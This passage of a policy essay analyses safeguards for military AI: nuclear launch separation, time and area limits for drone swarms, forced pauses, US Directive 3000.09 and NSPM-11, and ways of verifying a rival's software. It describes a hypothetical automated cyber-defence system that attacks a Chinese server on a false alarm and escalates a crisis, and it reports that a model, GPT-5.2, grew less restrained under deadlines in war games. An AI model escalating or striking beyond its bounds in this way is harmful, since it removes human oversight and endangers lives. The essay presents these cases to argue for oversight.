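Keeping AI out of the nuclear launch decision would barely slow it, because a leader would make that decision in person anyway. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees a growing international consensus for this separation. But the Soviet program VRYAN misled leaders even though it had no power to launch weapons, and AsiaOne cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, who finds signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. The separation would work better if leaders received AI-generated warnings labeled as such, along with the raw sensor data.

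Limits on area and duration depend on each other. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm that a brigade sends after a particular tank formation, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks. If the sighting is 20 minutes old and tanks drive at 40 kilometres an hour, they could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometres, and the swarm may meet tanks the brigade did not intend to target. If the sighting is five minutes old, the area is only 35 square kilometres. A short time limit therefore helps restrict the swarm to the intended tanks, much as a target list would.

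A forced pause gives leaders time to check their own information, but it may not be long enough for diplomacy. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom AsiaOne quotes, says the Chinese leadership may need "days if not longer" to settle on a response, so an hour's pause in Washington would not leave time for talks with Beijing. The pause could still expose a mistake like that of 9 November 1979, when screens at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had run a training scenario on the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing.

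That check worked because the satellites and radars did not depend on the computer with the error. Two AI models trained on the same data, or two displays fed by the same satellite, would give much weaker confirmation.

Armies already have a reason to give up safe defaults for lost communications, because a drone that flies home when it loses its radio link is useless against an enemy with good jammers. Just Security reports that Russia has used a drone in Ukraine, the V2U, that can reportedly choose and attack targets without any link to an operator. As a compromise, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, allows semi-autonomous weapons that lose contact to attack targets an operator has already selected, but not to select new ones. This restriction matters little when the targets are ships or buildings, but it may cause a mission to fail when they are tanks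 that scatter.

Testing is the only one of the seven safeguards that takes no time in battle, but ruling out rare failures requires many tests. To be 95 percent confident that a system makes a fatal error less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 consecutive cases without such an error. Those cases should include deadlines and accidents, since GPT-5.2 showed restraint in Payne's games until it faced deadlines.

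### A false report of an attack

Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, a faulty software update stops the cooling at a data centre in Oregon that handles supplies for the American Pacific Fleet. A month earlier, engineers had found Chinese hackers' code in the building's network. The monitoring software therefore reports a Chinese cyberattack, and the report goes to an automated defence system.

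| Minute | Without the safeguards | With the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The update stops the chillers | The update stops the chillers |
| 4 | Servers overheat, and the software reports an attack | Servers overheat, and the software reports an attack |
| 5 | The system disables a server in China that it takes for the source | The system blocks outside traffic and moves work to another site, but may not act outside American networks |
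| 6 | A Chinese air-defence network that used the server fails, and Chinese software reports a coming air strike | A named duty officer receives the alarm and the raw data |
| 8 | China moves missile launchers out of their shelters | She requests readings from separate network sensors and telephones the site |
| 10 | American software sees the launchers and recommends a strike | She keeps the defences up while she waits |
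| 11 | An officer approves, and the missiles leave | She keeps the defences up while she waits |
| 12 | The missiles are in flight | The sensors show no unusual traffic |
| 25 | An engineer finds the bad update, two minutes after the missiles hit | An engineer finds the bad update, and she cancels the alarm |

The launchers left their shelters only because of the American response to the original report, so their movement is not evidence of an attack on the data centre. Without the safeguards, an officer who saw the two warnings side by side, with a minute to decide, would have trouble noticing this, and the launchers would seem to confirm the report.

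Suppose the safeguards are in place and half of such alarms in a crisis are real. The separate sensors would detect 90 percent of real attacks and give a false alarm in 10 percent of other cases. They show no attack at minute 12, which lowers the chance of a real one from 50 percent to 10 percent. That is still too high to ignore, so the officer keeps the site closed to outside traffic. A one-hour pause before any attack on another country's systems prevents a rash response before the engineer calls.

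The safeguards would interrupt some of the fleet's supply orders for about 20 minutes. If the attack had been real, the hackers would have had those 20 minutes to work on the second site. The safeguards also look better in this example because the engineer finds the fault quickly. If she needed a day, the pause would end before she found it, and leaders would have to decide what to do while facing a 10 percent chance that China had attacked.

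### American and Chinese rules

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect in January 2023. It regulates autonomous weapons but does not ban them. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. DoD ManTech explains that some autonomous weapons need an additional senior review before development and before fielding. A weapon must also keep to the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask for new instructions.

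"Appropriate levels" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting. The directive does not require a "human in the loop", although a Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that Pentagon policy never used that phrase, and the revision did not add the requirement.

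The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), so the system that disabled the Chinese server in the example would fall outside it. It also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones, as Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. The Pentagon can waive the senior review for urgent military need, and Breaking Defense reports that as of 2019 no weapon had needed one. Congress has since required notice of waivers, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*.

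Software like Maven, which recommends targets but does not fire weapons, fits the directive poorly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The reviews would then cover the software that now accounts for most of the speed in targeting.

In June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 90-day deadline and required yearly reviews of the new version. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that are "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That definition sets no minimum time and does not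 call for independent information. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision could shorten testing and curtail human judgment. He also asked whether the Pentagon had studied attempts by adversaries to cause incidents deliberately (Senator Gallego's office, 2026).

The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. This protects troops from a supplier that shuts off its system during a war, but it also removes a check from outside the chain of command. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had taken coercive measures against Anthropic because the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

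A Senate committee has drafted firmer rules that largely follow the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). According to the Arms Control Association, autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how systems selected their targets and collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft endorses autonomous weapons in general and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would do much of the checking, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

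These provisions are not yet law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails into the annual defence bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

Only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no law requires anyone else to agree. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not undermine the principle of requiring human action to carry out such an order, but it attached no penalty. Guidance that accompanied Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI went further and barred agencies from removing humans from steps critical to informing or executing the president's decision. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its guidance. Its public text contains no rule on nuclear weapons, though it ordered a classified annex.

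The Senate draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid that use. Neither restriction would guard against a faulty warning like the one in 1979.

China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. According to AsiaOne, its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control and that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one. The two statements are compatible only if Chinese forces have detailed rules that outsiders cannot see.

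A Chinese white paper of November 2025 repeated the policy of never using nuclear weapons first and of keeping nuclear forces at the minimum national security requires, according to Liang (2026). According to American intelligence, China has put missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases. Silos are easier to find than mobile launchers, so Chinese leaders may feel more pressure to launch on warning of an attack, and the accuracy of that warning will matter more.

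Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* and its Chinese companions give American and Chinese experts a starting point, though none of these definitions is official. A useful definition would include numbers, such as the minimum time for a decision and how many independent sources must support it. Neither government has endorsed the Brookings proposals. In May, CNAS (2026) suggested that Trump move talks on AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could discuss such details.

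### Whether the side that pauses loses

A commander may object that a pause lets the enemy act unopposed. A mobile missile launcher can drive away within minutes of firing, so a fleet that waits an hour for permission to strike it will probably miss.

How much this matters depends on the odds and the stakes. Let q be the chance that an attack is real, D the extra damage a country suffers by waiting if it is, and W the damage it brings on itself by striking back at an attack that never happened, including any war that follows. Waiting is better if

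qD < (1 − q)W.

If half of all alarms are real, waiting is better as long as D is smaller than W. If 90 percent are real, D must be less than a ninth of W. Waiting also gives a country time to learn more, which is a further reason to pause that the formula leaves out.

The objection is strongest when D is very large because the attack would destroy a country's means of responding, as it could if a fleet's software ran in a single data centre. Backup sites and hidden forces reduce D, so a government that wants its officers to have time to think should fund those before it writes rules about pauses.

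Pakistan's experience in March 2022 shows that pausing before retaliating does not always do harm. India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. The Pakistani air force tracked it and did not strike back, and India admitted the mistake two days later. But this was a single unarmed missile in a fairly calm period, and waiting would have been far harder if ten missiles had arrived during a border clash.

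Some critics doubt that both sides would pause. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, claims that Beijing wants arms control for AI because it intends to cheat while American law makes the United States comply. The worry has some historical basis, since the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing the treaty that banned them. The risk of cheating is a good argument against a treaty on forced pauses, because a side that secretly removed its pauses could act faster.

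The argument is much weaker against testing or independent sensors, which protect a country from its own accidents whatever its rival does. The United States has had Directive 3000.09 since 2012 without asking China for anything in return. Even a ban on automated retaliation may be worth adopting alone, because one side's restraint is sometimes enough to contain a clash.

### Checking software that a rival cannot see

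Verifying a limit on software is harder than counting chips. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission by itself. An operator must still approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. A Chinese officer watching the drone cannot tell whether it needs that approval, and a software update could quickly remove the requirement. The Pentagon would not tell him either. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on its review of any particular weapon.

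Inspectors could read a weapon's code, but they would also learn how to defeat the weapon, and the owner could load different code after they left. Watching how drones behave at sea reveals fewer secrets. If a rival's drones held fire in 100 tense encounters, observers could be 95 percent confident that they would fire in fewer than 3 percent of similar encounters. But those encounters would not show how the drones would behave in a wartime mode that nobody had switched on.

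Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armed forces keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's command. The force would compute a short code called a hash from each record and immediately give it to an outside body. If a rival later alleged that a machine had acted alone, the force could release only that attack's record, and anyone could recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had altered the record since. The method cannot prove that the operator had thought about the decision or that the original record was accurate. The target-selection records in the Senate draft would supply much of the material for such a system if Washington chose to use them this way.

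Physical limits are easier to check than limits on software. Satellites can show whether a government keeps armed drone ships out of the Taiwan Strait, whatever software the ships run. But an admiral would most want the ships in the strait, so neither side is likely to accept a wide exclusion zone while it expects a war there.

A government can also make its rival's weapons safer by sharing safety methods, even when it cannot inspect the weapons. In the early 1960s the United States began to fit nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent a crew from arming a weapon without a code. In December 1962 the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech, partly hoping that Moscow would adopt something similar. Washington could not inspect Soviet warheads, but the Soviet leadership had its own reasons to keep officers from launching without orders.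 China's Communist Party is at least as anxious to control its army. If the Pentagon published its methods for testing decision-support software under deadlines and false alarms, Chinese engineers would have good reason to use them, even if Beijing never acknowledged it.
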